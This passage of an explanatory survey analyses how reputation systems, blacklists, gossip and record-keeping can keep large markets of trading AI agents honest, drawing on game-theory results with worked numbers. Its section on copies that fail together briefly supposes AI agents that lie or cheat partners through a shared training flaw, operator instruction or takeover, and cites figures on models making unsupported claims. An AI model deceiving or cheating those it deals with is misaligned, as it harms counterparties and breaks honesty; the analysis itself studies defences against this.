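Those shared observations reveal what any single agent did, even though nobody knows who met whom. When two partners are both honest or both dishonest, they add two agents to the count for that outcome, so each count is even across the whole group. If an odd number of the other agents report mutual honesty, the missing one must be the agent under review, so it and its partner were both honest. If an odd number report mutual dishonesty, both were dishonest. If both counts are even, the agent and its partner made different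 moves, and the one report without a counterpart shows which of them cheated.

A receiver might still see the sender's signal so often that it concludes nobody else can have received it, and exploit this. To prevent this, a few agents occasionally jam the channel at random. A receiver that sees an unlikely run of signals then attributes it to jamming and infers that the others have noticed the trouble too.

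Deb and colleagues conclude that sufficiently patient agents can achieve the same payoffs with or without information-sharing institutions such as ratings systems. The value of these institutions must therefore come from helping less patient agents, or from making honesty simpler and more robust. The agents in the running example are clearly on the impatient side, since a sender needs about 14 million dealings to meet every other agent at least once, and a single yes-or-no message takes twice as long. Deb and colleagues regard their construction as far too complicated to describe how anyone behaves.

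### Errors, and which limit comes first

Under plain contagion, one mistaken lie permanently ends honesty. Ellison's amnesties help here too, because they make the collapse temporary. If δ first approaches 1 and the error rate ε′ then approaches 0, breakdowns become rare while their average length stays finite, so agents are honest in almost every period. Deb and colleagues also extend their folk theorem to agents that see their partners' moves almost perfectly.

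Ellison's result keeps N fixed while ε′ shrinks, so Nε′, the expected number of errors per period market-wide, shrinks too. Wolitzky points out that the result does not carry over if the market grows while Nε′ stays the same. As a rough calculation for the running example, suppose that just one agent in the million lies by mistake in each period. Five periods after an amnesty, about 60 agents are already dishonest, though hardly anyone else has noticed. An agent that now lies on purpose brings the general breakdown forward by only about 0.02 periods, so it loses less than 0.05 and gains 0.5. Agents can foresee this, so the threat fails even though only one move in a million is a mistake. With p = 0.9, some 100,000 agents would record a false failure in every period.

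A milder form of contagion is more robust to mistakes. Dilmé (2014), a working paper with the same title as Wolitzky's survey, studies strategies close to tit-for-tat, in which an agent usually does to its next partner what its last partner did to it. A lie then passes from one agent to another without multiplying. Such equilibria can hold despite errors, and even with a known, small number of permanent cheats. But the deterrent is weak, because a liar suffers only if its own lie comes back to it. With g = ℓ = 0.5 and δ = 0.999, Dilmé's condition for the prisoner's dilemma allows at most about 2,000 agents, and errors lower that limit further.

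### A few agents that always cheat

An agent that is dishonest in every period is worse than random errors, because it restarts the contagion after each amnesty. In *A Few Bad Apples Spoil the Barrel*, Sugaya and Wolitzky (2020) quote Ellison's earlier warning that a single such player would defeat the contagion strategies, and they prove that no other strategies do any better in a large anonymous market.

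Their theorem concerns markets in which some agents are bad types, which cheat in every period whatever the incentives. In the simplest version, each agent is independently a bad type with probability ε, so nobody knows exactly how many there are.

The theorem also requires anonymity. An agent chooses its move without knowing whom it faces, so its payoff depends only on its own move and on how many others are honest. This restricts what agents know when they act, but it does not restrict what they learn afterwards. The theorem would still hold if every agent could read a complete log of past moves, because the log is useless to an agent that cannot tell which entry belongs to its partner. (Once partners can recognise one another, very patient agents can at least treat each partner separately.)

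Dishonesty must also be dominant in a slightly stronger sense than usual. Whenever one agent cheats and another is honest, the cheat must earn more on average over the partners it might meet. The prisoner's dilemma satisfies this. Finally, N must be large enough to make the number of bad types hard to predict. There is no condition on δ, so making the agents more patient cannot help.

The proof supposes that there are 10,000 bad types and that one ordinary agent imitates them. The market then behaves exactly as if there were 10,001 bad types, so the other agents must respond to the imitator as they would to one more genuine bad type. One more would be unremarkable, because a count of 10,001 is almost as likely as 10,000 when ε = 1% and N = 1,000,000.

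To deter the imitator, honesty throughout the market would have to fall noticeably with each additional cheat. With g = ℓ = 0.5, a permanent cheat earns at least 1.5 times as much as an ordinary agent in the same market. To remove ordinary agents' incentive to cheat for every possible number of permanent cheats, their payoff must fall by a third with each one added. It cannot start above 1, so ten cheats would bring it below 0.02. If agents do not know the number of cheats, this needs to hold only on average. But at ε = 1% the number usually lies between 9,800 and 10,200, and payoffs cannot drop sharply at each of those 400 steps unless they are close to zero over most of the range.

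Sugaya and Wolitzky (2020), in *Do a Few Bad Apples Spoil the Barrel?*, an earlier version of the paper, turn this argument into a ceiling on the average payoff of ordinary agents:

average payoff ≤ v × (1 + g)/min(g, ℓ).

Here v measures how much the probability distribution of the number of bad types changes when one more is added. It lies between 0 and 1, and when types are independent it roughly equals the probability of the most likely number of bad types. For N = 1,000,000 and g = ℓ = 0.5, the ceiling is 3v.

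| Chance that an agent always cheats | Expected number of such agents | v | Ceiling on average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 | 0.37 | none below 1 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 0.13 | 0.38 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 0.040 | 0.12 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.013 | 0.04 |
| 1 in 100 | 10,000 | 0.004 | 0.01 |

Unlike most results in this area, the inequality holds for any N and δ, so these figures are more precise than order-of-magnitude estimates. Full honesty would give 1. A hundred permanent cheats in a market of a million are enough to reduce that by at least 88%, even though most agents would not meet a cheat in 1,000 dealings.

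The damage comes from uncertainty about the number of cheats rather than the number itself. If everyone knew that there were exactly 100, a 101st could in principle be detected, and the ceiling would disappear. Dilmé's equilibria assume a known number, so they do not contradict the theorem. Participants in a real market probably could not know the number so precisely.

Sugaya and Wolitzky's theorem still holds if some pairs meet more often than others, as long as the difference is small. For g = 0.5, the most likely pair can be at most about 22% more likely to meet than the least likely pair. The theorem may therefore not apply to a market whose directory strongly steers agents towards certain partners.

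Splitting the market into small groups also helps, but members give up nearly all their potential partners and are still only partly protected. In the earlier version of the paper, the best group size is on the order of 1/ε, or about 100 agents when ε = 1%, if the gains from trade rise in proportion to group size. With plain contagion, a group of 100 stays honest only if it contains no bad types, which has a probability of 37%.

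### Copies that fail together

Independence is a natural assumption for human traders, but many AI agents are copies of the same model, so a flaw in training could make every copy cheat. Sugaya and Wolitzky do not discuss AI agents, so what follows is an inference from their theorem. The theorem requires smoothness, which means that v is close to zero, but does not strictly require independence.

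Suppose that all one million agents run the same model. With probability 1%, the model has a flaw that makes every copy cheat in every period, and otherwise no copy is a bad type. An agent without the flaw then knows that no other agent has it. If it cheats, the market has exactly one cheat, which could not have happened otherwise. So v equals 1, and the ceiling of 3v is no restriction. Contagion works as well as it did without bad types, and the market is honest with probability 99%. In the other 1% of cases, every agent cheats and no reputation system could help.

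More variety makes things worse in this setting. With ten models of 100,000 copies each, and an independent 1% chance of a flaw in each model, v is still 1. But contagion now fails if any of the ten is flawed, so the market has only about a 90% chance of being honest. With 1,000 models of 1,000 copies each, at least one is almost certain to be flawed. The theorem still sets no ceiling, because the number of cheats is always a multiple of 1,000, but this does not mean that agents have a workable way to stay honest.

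Correlation weaker than all-or-none failure does not help. Suppose an update gives every copy the same failure rate, either 0.1% or 5%, and nobody knows which. The copies' failures are correlated because they share the update, but given the rate, each copy fails independently. The exact number of cheats is as hard to predict as before, and Sugaya and Wolitzky confirm that such types satisfy their condition. The ceiling on the average payoff would be about 0.04.

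A few independent cheats also undo the benefit of all-or-none failure. Suppose that, besides the 1% risk of a common flaw, each agent has an independent one-in-10,000 chance of being a permanent cheat because its operator told it to lie or an attacker has taken it over. If the common flaw is absent, there are about 100 cheats, give or take ten, and the ceiling is 0.12 again.

The figures for unsupported claims in *Toolflation* suggest that dishonesty varies with the model, but they are averages and do not show whether all copies misbehaved or only some. Copies of one model also work from different instructions and deal with different partners, which gives them separate occasions to fail. If the players are the operators, as in the running example, sharing a model does little to make their intentions alike. Operators will mostly decide independently whether to defraud, and ten who do so in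 a market of a million would be enough to hold the average payoff to 0.38.

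## Names and gossip

When agents can recognise one another, they can be dishonest with a known cheat and honest with everyone else, so a few permanent cheats no longer force them to punish either everybody or nobody. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2021), in *Communication and Community Enforcement*, worked out how far this helps a large market. As under anonymous matching, agents meet at random to play the prisoner's dilemma, and each is a bad type with independent probability ε. But each agent now sees its partner's name before choosing a move and remembers what that partner did in earlier dealings.

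### When pairwise memory is enough

If each agent plays grim trigger separately with every partner, bad types do limited damage, because a bad type can cheat a given agent only once.

The weakness is again that any two partners rarely meet. With δ = 0.999, g = ℓ = 0.5 and ε = 1%, the threat of losing one partner's honesty deters cheating only in markets of up to about 2,000 agents.

Under Sugaya and Wolitzky's general condition, pairwise memory can sustain honesty if (1 − δ)N tends to 0. In the running example (1 − δ)N is 1,000, so the market has 1,000 agents for every dealing an agent can expect to have. If (1 − δ)N instead grows without bound and agents cannot talk, the average payoff falls to 0 in every equilibrium. If (1 − δ)N stays constant, some honesty may survive, but usually not the full range of outcomes that a folk theorem would allow.

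### One bit per dealing

Contagion cannot replace pairwise memory where that fails, because bad types would keep triggering it. The punishment has to target only the cheat, and in a large market third parties have to carry it out, so they need to know who cheated. Without messages, an agent learns only whether its partner was honest in each dealing, which is one bit of information. Keeping track of N agents takes on the order of N bits, and therefore on the order of N dealings. A punishment that arrives so late does not deter an agent that expects far fewer than N dealings.

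Agents could try to do better by using their moves as a code. The proof rules this out in the limit with a result from information theory. One agent's influence on another is how much the probabilities of what the second has seen change if the first is a bad type. If the second agent has seen a single bit, the combined influence of all the others is greatest when that bit records something like a majority vote. Each voter then changes the result with a probability of about 1/√N, so the total influence is about √N. If the agent has seen k bits, the best scheme splits the population into k groups and holds a separate vote in each, for a total of about √(kN).

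The average influence per agent is therefore at most about √(k/N), times a constant that depends on ε. Unless k is comparable to N, an agent's conduct has hardly any effect on what others see, so they cannot punish the agent for cheating. The folk theorem for anonymous strangers avoids this problem because it fixes N and then makes agents as patient as necessary. Here N and δ change together, so the speed of communication matters.

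For a market of a given size, the inequalities in the proof imply a ceiling on the average payoff. With g = ℓ = 0.5 and a small ε, it is about

5.3/√(ε(1 − δ)N).

For the running example with ε = 1%, this gives a ceiling of 1.7, which rules nothing out because full honesty has a payoff of 1. Pairwise memory is too weak in that market, but the theorem does not settle whether some elaborate code could do better. The ceiling is 0.17 for 100 million agents and 0.05 for a billion.

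A few agents that are honest whatever the incentives, perhaps because of their training, would change the result only a little. Sugaya and Wolitzky show that if a share ε′ of agents follow fixed strategies other than always cheating, the limit on the average payoff rises from 0 to ε′(1 + g), or 0.075 with 5% of such agents. Correlation between bad types matters more. The more closely agents' types are correlated, the larger the market must be for the theorem to apply, and the theorem never applies if all agents fail together.

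### Blacklists

Agents can sustain honesty again once partners can talk before they act. In the simpler of Sugaya and Wolitzky's two schemes, each agent keeps a blacklist of agents that it believes have cheated an ordinary agent. When two agents meet, they exchange lists, and each adds the other's entries to its own. Each is then dishonest if its partner is on its list and honest otherwise. If the partner cheats, the agent adds the partner's name to its list.

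News of a lie spreads about as fast as contagion, so in the running example everyone probably knows after 24 periods. The liar will not pass on its own name, but this hardly slows the news. As with contagion, honesty requires that (1 − δ) log N tend to 0. In the running example, (1 − δ) log₂ N is about 0.02.

Unlike contagion, gossip includes names, so only the liar suffers. If 1% of the million agents are bad types, nearly every agent has all 10,000 of them on its list after about 30 periods. Ordinary agents then earn about 0.99 per dealing on average, compared with at most 0.01 in the same market without names.

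No word-of-mouth scheme can do much better, since news can reach at most 2ᵗ agents in t periods. At δ = 0.999 this hardly limits the size of the market, because lying becomes worthwhile only if news takes more than about 1,100 periods to spread, which corresponds to a market of about 2¹¹⁰⁰ agents.

Agents can also talk between trades. Sugaya and Wolitzky extend the model to agents that trade and talk at different rates, and find that honesty requires frequent trades and news that spreads quickly in real time. Agents that trade once a day but exchange lists with a random contact every minute would all know about a lie within half an hour, well before the liar's next trade. Honesty breaks down again if agents talk too rarely compared with how often they trade.

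### How long the messages must be

Sugaya and Wolitzky's 2020 draft of *Communication and Community Enforcement* shows that gossip can sustain honesty in a large market only if the number of possible messages grows exponentially with N, the number of agents. Messages must therefore grow in length roughly in proportion to N, enough to hold a yes-or-no verdict on a fixed fraction of all agents. A general warning that cheating is increasing would not be enough.

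A blacklist with one bit for each of a million agents takes 125 kilobytes. If 1% of the agents are on it, compression can reduce it to about 10 kilobytes. Software can exchange a file of this size before every deal, which human traders could never do. The next table uses δ = 0.999 and ε = 1%.

| Agents in the market | (1 − δ)N | Ceiling on average payoff without messages | Periods until gossip reaches everyone | Uncompressed blacklist |
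|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | none below 1 | 13 | 125 bytes |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | none below 1 | 24 | 125 kilobytes |
| 100,000,000 | 100,000 | 0.17 | 31 | 12.5 megabytes |
| 1,000,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 0.05 | 34 | 125 megabytes |

Shorter messages may be enough, because agents could send one another only the latest changes and build up their lists over many dealings. The published paper proves that honesty breaks down if each agent receives K extra bits per period and (1 − δ)N/K grows without bound. For the running example, this suggests a minimum on the order of 1,000 bits (125 bytes) per dealing, far less than the full list.

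The limit does not apply to information about the partner an agent is about to deal with. If each agent can learn from a source outside the market whether its current partner is in good standing, one bit per dealing can be enough to keep agents honest, even in an infinite population. Somebody then has to keep the full list of who is in good standing and answer the queries.

### Where the blacklist scheme breaks down

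Suppose an ordinary agent cheats once and ends up on everyone's list. Its next partner is supposed to punish it by cheating it. But the partner would then have cheated an ordinary agent, which would put the partner's name on a list too. The partner would rather stay honest, so the threat of punishment isn't credible.

As a simple fix, the 2020 draft suggests listing an agent only if it cheated a partner that was honest in the same dealing. A blacklisted agent expects dishonesty and is dishonest in return, so its punisher stays off the lists. A spiteful blacklisted agent could still get its punisher listed by being honest with it and accepting the loss of ℓ, unless the rule also exempted agents that cheat a partner already on the lists.

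A more serious problem arises if nearly everyone turns out to be a bad type. Suppose an agent has seen and heard of so many cheats that it believes only one other ordinary agent is left. The two meet about once in a million periods, so each prefers to cheat when they do, even if the other's name isn't on any list. In the running example, a rough estimate is that honesty stops being worthwhile when fewer than about 500 of the million agents are ordinary.

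With ε = 1%, this will practically never happen. But agents cannot simply agree to stop being honest if it does, because each would have to judge whether its partner thinks too few ordinary agents are left, whether the partner thinks others think so, and so on. Sugaya and Wolitzky warn that such doubts can unravel the equilibrium even when nobody considers the event likely. They therefore claim only that blacklists are an approximate equilibrium, in which no agent can raise its expected average payoff by more than a small amount.

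### What an exact equilibrium takes

Their exact construction starts with a census period, in which every ordinary agent is honest and every bad type cheats. Play then proceeds in long blocks. At the beginning of each block, all agents are dishonest while they exchange messages about who was honest in the first period. If the honest share of the population was below a chosen threshold, nobody is honest for the rest of the block. Otherwise, ordinary agents follow the agreed plan, which can be mutual honesty, and pause at intervals to report what they have seen. If an agent cheats because the census result never reached it, the others can confirm this from their own records and excuse the agent.

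Each report includes the chain of agents that passed it on. For example, a report might read "Carol cheated David in period 5, according to Bob, who told Alice." The others judge Carol using only reports whose chains don't include her. Both participants in a dealing can also report on it. Sugaya and Wolitzky's online appendix shows that a lone liar can therefore make reports inconsistent but cannot get anyone to believe a false one.

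A familiar way to get agents to report truthfully is to put them in a fixed order. Each agent uses reports about the next agent's conduct to decide whether that agent will have a good or a bad block. The decision affects only the next agent's payoff, so no other agent gains by distorting the reports.

This turns the approximate result into a full folk theorem, but no market could use the scheme, so the blacklist is the more useful result in practice. Each agent needs a separate plan for every possible outcome of the census, and a census of a million agents has 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ outcomes. With the proof's parameters and g = ℓ = 0.5, a single block would last more than a billion dealings. Sugaya and Wolitzky say that these strategies should not be taken literally, and they leave open whether simpler ones could form an exact equilibrium.

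### Honest agents on the list

The theorems assume that each partner sees without error what the other did. With p = 0.9, blacklists would ruin the market. After 20 dealings, 88% of honest agents would have at least one false failure recorded against them, and about 24 dealings later nearly everyone would be shunning them.

Sugaya and Wolitzky prove that honesty is impossible without messages, but their proof does not apply to a market in which agents sometimes cheat by accident. They leave open what happens with this kind of noise.

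One remedy is to list an agent only after several failures, but this complicates gossip. Two lists of names are easy to merge, because a name on both still counts once. But if two partners each report three failures by the same agent, the reports may cover the same three dealings or six different ones. The messages would have to identify each dealing, which would make them much longer.

### False accusations

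The other assumption is that bad types do not use gossip to hurt anyone. The 2020 draft describes them as "uncooperative and selfish, but not malevolent". In the published version, nothing a bad type says can change how others treat it, so a selfish one has no reason to lie. The theorems do not cover an agent that wants to harm others.

A single malicious agent could destroy the simple scheme by giving its next partner a list of every other name in the market. Agents add whatever entries they receive, so after about 24 periods nearly every agent would have all the others on its list. A more careful attacker could add only its competitors. Ordinary agents might lie too, because the scheme makes them indifferent between true and false reports, so even the smallest benefit from a rival's exclusion would give them a reason to report falsely.

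The exact construction is also vulnerable to a malicious agent that tells different partners different versions of its own census report. The others notice the inconsistency, but the strategy then requires them to be dishonest for the rest of the block, and the attacker can repeat the attack in the next block. Two liars who work together could also vouch for each other's false claims, since a chain that leaves out one of them may still include the other.

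An agent can profit just by threatening to make a false accusation. *The Use and Misuse of Coordinated Punishments* (Barron and Guo, 2021) models a principal, such as an employer, that deals with a series of agents who talk to one another. An agent can shirk and then demand payment by threatening to tell the others that the principal cheated. Barron and Guo show that such threats can completely undermine cooperation. Investigating whether the accuser did its own part can deter these threats, as can an ongoing relationship between the principal and each agent, but investigating the accused typically does not help. A market for AI agents would face the same risk if buyers could demand refunds by threatening to blacklist an honest seller.

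Sugaya and Wolitzky acknowledge that little is known about how well reputation systems withstand malicious reports. They suggest studying agents that make such reports as well as those that cheat in their dealings. This is probably the most important gap in the theory for open markets, because agents lose almost nothing by making false accusations.

### Gossip over a fixed network

Random matching makes lies easier to catch, because news travels by many routes and no single agent can block them all. Agents that always talk to the same contacts may not have this protection. Benso (2025), in *A Folk Theorem for Indefinitely Repeated Network Games*, studied players on a fixed network who see only their neighbours' moves and can message only those neighbours. Benso proved that a folk theorem holds if and only if the network is 2-connected, meaning that removing any one player leaves the rest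 connected. Renault and Tomala had already shown in 1998 that this condition is necessary.

In a 2-connected network, any two players lie on a common loop, so news about a cheat can travel in both directions. Benso's protocol uses this to expose false accusations. Every message carries a random number that only the sender's neighbours see. If a neighbour catches the sender in a lie, it passes the true number around the loop, and otherwise it passes on a made-up one. A player that hears an accusation waits, and ignores it if the accuser's true number arrives from another direction.

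Everyone learns of a real offence within 1 + (n − 3)(2n − 3) periods, where n is the length of the longest loop. For 100 players in a ring this is 19,110 periods, far too long for agents with δ = 0.999. The limit can be much shorter in networks with a different shape. If every agent has links to two registries that both see its moves, the network is 2-connected and its longest loop has four members, so the limit is six periods, however many agents there are. If every agent reports to only one registry and has no other contacts, the network is not 2-connected, because the registry could suppress or invent any news.

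The guarantee holds only if at most one player misbehaves in each period and neighbours see one another's moves without error. Benso conjectures that withstanding k simultaneous offenders would require a 2k-connected network, in which every player has at least 2k neighbours. Under this conjecture, if 10,000 bad agents in the running example all lied at once, each agent would need direct links to at least 20,000 others.

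## What a record must show

Word of a lie takes about 24 dealings to reach everyone in a market of a million agents. It never reaches everyone in an infinite market, which is how economists model the largest platforms. Two partners there never meet again and have no later partners in common, so neither memory nor contagion can keep agents honest. An agent can judge its partner only by looking up a record of the partner's past before it moves.

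*Record-Keeping and Cooperation in Large Societies* (Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky, 2021) works out what such a record has to contain. In its model, each agent stays in the market after a dealing with probability δ, and newcomers with empty records replace those that leave. Partners see only each other's records. A first-order record depends only on the agent's past actions. A second-order record also depends on what its partners did in the same dealings, and an interdependent record depends on the partners' own records as well. eBay's ratings are first-order. On Airbnb, users can also look up the feedback that a partner left about its past partners.

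The difference matters as soon as somebody has to punish. Suppose an agent with a spotless record meets a known cheat and is dishonest with it. The cheat expects this and is dishonest too. The punisher's record then gains one of these entries:

| Type of record | Entry |
|---|---|
| First-order | Dishonest |
| Second-order | Dishonest with a dishonest partner |
| Interdependent | Dishonest with a partner in bad standing |

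A later partner that reads only "dishonest" cannot tell the punisher from a cheat.

### Standing

One remedy is to label each agent's standing as good or bad. Two agents are honest with each other when both are in good standing and dishonest otherwise. An agent loses its good standing if it is dishonest with a partner in good standing, but not if it is dishonest with a partner in bad standing.

If labels are accurate and permanent, δ has to reach only the same threshold as for two partners who see everything, which is one third for g = 0.5, regardless of the market's size. The punisher keeps its label and avoids the loss ℓ, so it strictly prefers to punish. Okuno-Fujiwara and Postlewaite, who called the label a status, proved in 1995 that without errors such records can support any action that gives everyone more than the lowest payoff the others can force on them.

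Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky object in *Simple Records Support Robust Indirect Reciprocity* (2019) that standing takes too much information. Working out an agent's standing requires knowing how its past partners behaved, how their partners behaved, and so on without end. A registry that stores every label avoids this regress, because each label already sums up the earlier history.

The 2021 paper shows that agents don't need stored labels if partners move simultaneously. An agent in bad standing is always dishonest, so its action reveals its standing. It is therefore enough to use the same rule that protected punishers from the blacklist, which counts dishonesty as an offence only if the partner was honest. In the general proof, the honest victim of a cheat also loses good standing, but the prisoner's dilemma does not require this because avoiding the loss ℓ is reason enough to punish.

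This result holds in the limit of long lifetimes and rare errors. In one version, offenders regain good standing after a fixed number of dealings in which both sides are dishonest. The number must be high enough to deter cheating and low enough to keep most agents in good standing. For g = 0.5 and accurate records, one such dealing is enough to deter cheating, because the offender loses about 1 in it.

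The shortcut fails if one agent can act first. A known cheat could then act honestly before its partner moves. If the partner punished it anyway, the record would show dishonesty towards an honest agent, which counts as an offence. To avoid that, the partner would prefer to be honest, and the cheat would escape punishment. A stored label solves this because it excuses the punishment whichever agent moves first.

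### When the record shows only the agent's own actions

With a first-order record, every dishonest act has the same future cost, whoever the partner was. Call this cost L. An agent is honest with an honest partner only if L is greater than g. It punishes a known cheat only if L is less than ℓ, since otherwise it would rather protect its record and let the cheat exploit it. Both conditions hold only if

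g < L < ℓ.

When g < ℓ, an agent gives up less by being honest if its partner is honest too, and economists call the two agents' honesty strategic complements. When g > ℓ, they call it strategic substitutes.

If g ≥ ℓ, any agent with enough at stake to be honest with honest partners is honest with cheats too. Agents then ignore their partners' records, a bad record costs nothing, and everybody cheats. Clark and colleagues prove that this is the only outcome for every first-order record system and every δ, provided that agents must strictly prefer the moves they are supposed to make. (The condition reverses if agents can delete entries, as Pei (2024), in *Community Enforcement with Endogenous Records*, found: substitutes can then support some honesty and complements cannot.)

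The running example, with g = ℓ = 0.5, fails this condition, and many real markets may too. If honesty costs an agent c and is worth b to its partner, whatever the partner does, then g and ℓ both equal c/(b − c). This is the case when two agents sell each other unrelated services. In a joint project, where honest work is wasted unless both sides do their share, ℓ is more likely to exceed g.

Takahashi (2010), in *Community enforcement when players observe partners' past play*, avoided the condition by making agents indifferent between honesty and cheating. In a simple version for the running example, an agent is honest if its partner's last act was honest, and otherwise cheats with probability one third. Cheating now gains an agent 0.5 but creates a one-in-three chance that its next partner cheats. A cheating partner lowers the agent's payoff by 1.5 whatever the agent itself does, so the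 expected loss is also 0.5, and the agent has no reason to break the rule.

But indifferent agents have no reason to consult the record. *Community enforcement with observation costs* (Awaya, 2014) points out that Takahashi's result fails if checking a partner's past has even a tiny cost, and uses messages between partners to restore it. Under standing, agents do have a reason to check. If 1% of partners are in bad standing and ℓ = 0.5, an agent that doesn't check loses 0.5 once in 100 dealings on average, so it would pay up to 0.005 per check.

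When g < ℓ, strict incentives are possible, but L has to lie between g and ℓ. At δ = 0.999, permanent loss of trust makes L nearly 1,000, which is far too large. The solution is again to split the dealings into separate games. For g = 0.5 and ℓ = 0.6, this takes between 981 and 1,098 games, so an agent with 1,000 dealings would play each game about once.

Punishers suffer too, because each gets a bad record and is then punished by later partners. Wolitzky notes that in a fixed population with errors, this eventually leads everyone to cheat. Newcomers with clean records can prevent that, but the conditions are stricter. Clark and colleagues find that when records contain errors, complements can support full honesty in the limit if g < 1 or ℓ > g + g², and no honesty otherwise. They assume that partners never settle for one self-enforcing outcome when another would be better for both.

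The required ℓ therefore jumps from 1 to 2 as g passes 1. When g is above 1, agents can be kept honest only if some of them are honest even when dealing with known cheats. In the paper's construction, these are agents one offence away from permanent bad standing. They accept the loss ℓ because cheating would use up their last chance. Their honesty slows the spread of bad records.

### Refusing to deal

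These difficulties arise because the punishment looks the same as the offence. Suppose instead that an agent can refuse to deal, which gives both sides a payoff between 0 and 1. Refusing hurts a partner that wanted an honest deal, but no agent gains by refusing an honest partner, so the record can treat refusals as harmless and count only dishonest acts. Clark and colleagues show that first-order records can then support honesty, whether g is larger or smaller than ℓ.

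For AI agents, the simplest remedy is probably to let them decline an offer, since software that can accept one can usually also turn it down. An agent that met a known cheat would refuse to deal with it, and the agent's record would show "declined".

### Tolerating a fixed number of offences

Splitting dealings into a thousand separate games is hardly practical. Clark and colleagues (2019) study a simpler rule for agents that cannot refuse to deal. An agent's record counts its dishonest acts, plus any honest acts the system wrongly marked as dishonest. The agent is in good standing while its count is below a limit K, and two partners are honest only if both are in good standing.

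The limit K must be high enough that errors do not put nearly everyone in bad standing. If it is too high, newcomers can cheat for a long time before they have anything to fear. With long lifetimes and rare errors, some K works if

g < ℓ/(1 + ℓ).

For g = 0.5, this means ℓ must be greater than 1. The condition comes from two constraints on μ, the share of agents in good standing.

First, an agent one offence short of the limit must be willing to punish a partner in bad standing. If it is honest instead, it loses ℓ but stays below the limit, and it can expect μ/(1 − μ) more honest dealings before it meets another such partner. It punishes only if ℓ is greater than this, so μ must be less than ℓ/(1 + ℓ).

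The other constraint is that g cannot exceed μ, or a newcomer would cheat. An agent in good standing earns μ per dealing, but its lifetime average is μ², because both partners must be in good standing. Its marks therefore lower its payoff by an average of μ(1 − μ) per dealing. It gets at least 1 − μ marks per dealing, one for each partner it punishes, so a mark lowers a newcomer's payoff by at most μ.

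With g = 0.5 and ℓ = 2.5, at most about 71% of agents can be in good standing in the limit, and at that maximum about half of all dealings are honest. Clark and colleagues found that letting honest acts improve the record does not raise this maximum.

Their formulas also apply outside the limiting case. In the running example with ℓ = 2.5, if the system wrongly marks one honest act in ten as dishonest, a limit of K = 450 gives an equilibrium with 74% of agents in good standing. The limit has to be this high because an agent in good standing collects about 330 marks per 1,000 dealings, more than three quarters of them for punishing others.

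### A sample of past dealings

Agents may see only part of a partner's history. In *Observations on Cooperation* (Heller and Mohlin, 2017), each agent privately samples at least two of its partner's past dealings, and a few agents follow fixed strategies whatever the incentives.

These few agents are enough to destroy equilibria like Takahashi's when g > ℓ. Because of them, an agent with more dishonest acts in its sample is more likely to cheat. But when g > ℓ, an agent gains most by cheating partners that are likely to be honest. Agents would therefore treat partners with bad samples better than partners with good ones, and an agent that always cheats would do best.

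When g < ℓ, agents can remain honest. They act honestly if they see no dishonest act in the sample and dishonestly if they see two or more. If they see exactly one, they punish it by acting dishonestly some of the time. If they never punished a single offence, an agent could cheat occasionally at almost no risk. If they always did, each offence would on average cause at least two more, and dishonesty would spread. In an example with g = 1, ℓ = 3, samples of two, and committed agents that cheat half the time, the right frequency of punishment for a single offence is one in six.

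Heller and Mohlin also varied what the sample shows about each dealing:

| What an agent sees of each sampled dealing | Full honesty possible when |
|---|---|
| What its partner did | g < ℓ |
| Only whether both sides were honest | g < (1 + ℓ)/2 |
| What both sides did | g < (1 + ℓ)/2 |
| What its partner did, but only if the other side was honest | always |

More context can therefore do harm. With g = 2 and ℓ = 2.5, agents can be honest if they see only their partner's past actions, but not if they see both sides' actions in those dealings. Deterring such a strong temptation to cheat takes so much punishment that an agent seen cheating an honest partner is more likely to be an ordinary punisher than a committed cheat. The equilibrium requires agents to treat mutual cheating more leniently, but they no longer have a reason to, because it is now the worse sign.

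This seems to conflict with the finding that second-order records work in every prisoner's dilemma. The likely explanation is that Clark and colleagues' agents see the same records, so a cheat knows that its partner will punish it and is dishonest too. With private samples, an agent may not expect punishment. It then stays honest, which makes the punishment look like an offence. The record in the last row of the table avoids the worst of this problem by leaving out any dealing in which the other side cheated, so dishonesty towards a known cheat doesn't count against an agent.

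### Sellers, buyers and short memories

If only the seller can cheat, the record need not show any context, because a buyer that refuses to trust a known liar has no record of its own to protect. Clark and colleagues note that counting the seller's offences and setting a suitable limit always works when lifetimes are long and errors are rare. Once a seller exceeds the limit, it lies because it expects no trust, and buyers withhold trust because they expect it to lie. Buyers therefore have a reason to punish, which they lack in an anonymous market.

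The difficulty comes when records expire. Amazon summarises a seller's performance over the past 12 months, and US credit files drop bankruptcies after seven or ten years. *Community Enforcement of Trust with Bounded Memory* (Bhaskar and Thomas, 2019) studies markets in which a liar should be excluded for a time and then readmitted, and finds that trust is impossible there if buyers see the full recent history.

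Suppose buyers see a seller's last 12 dealings in order. A seller whose only lie is about to drop out of view has the same reason to be honest as one with a clean record, so the next buyer will trust it. Exclusion then lasts only 11 dealings. The same argument applies to a seller one dealing away from that point, and so on until lying leads to no exclusion at all. The result assumes that equilibria must survive small private shocks to payoffs, which rules out relying on indifferent buyers.

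A coarser record restores trust. If buyers learn only whether a seller lied at any time in the window, they cannot distinguish sellers whose last lie is about to drop out of it from recent liars, which have little to lose by lying again.

The window has to be long if sellers are patient. If a buyer trusts a seller that has just lied, the seller can lie again and be excluded from only one more dealing, at the end of the window. With g = 0.5 and δ = 0.999, this loss is below 0.5 only if the window covers at least 693 dealings. *Community Enforcement of Trust* (Bhaskar and Thomas, 2018), an earlier draft, shows that a shorter exclusion can work if buyers trust marked sellers some of the time. Sellers that lie again then stay in the marked group longer, which keeps the group risky enough for buyers to remain wary. Charging sellers a small fee to propose a deal also helps, because marked sellers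 that plan to lie have more reason to pay it than other marked sellers do.

### What the log has to contain

Each rule needs different fields in the log of a dealing. The last column applies to long lifetimes and rare errors.

| Rule | Own action | Partner's action | Partner's label at the time | ℓ required if g = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count of offences | yes | no | no | above 1 |
| Own history, split into separate games | yes, in order | no | no | above 0.5 |
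| Own history, with refusals as a separate entry | yes | no | no | any |
| Standing, simultaneous moves | yes | yes | no | any |
| Standing, any order of moves | yes | no | yes | any |
| One-sided trade | seller's only | no | no | not applicable |

The record must show the partner's label at the time of the dealing. If it stored only the partner's name and agents looked up the current label, agents that had punished a cheat would look like offenders once the cheat regained good standing. The record should also include the partner's action. Otherwise, if a partner in good standing cheats first and the agent retaliates in the same dealing, the retaliation counts as an offence.

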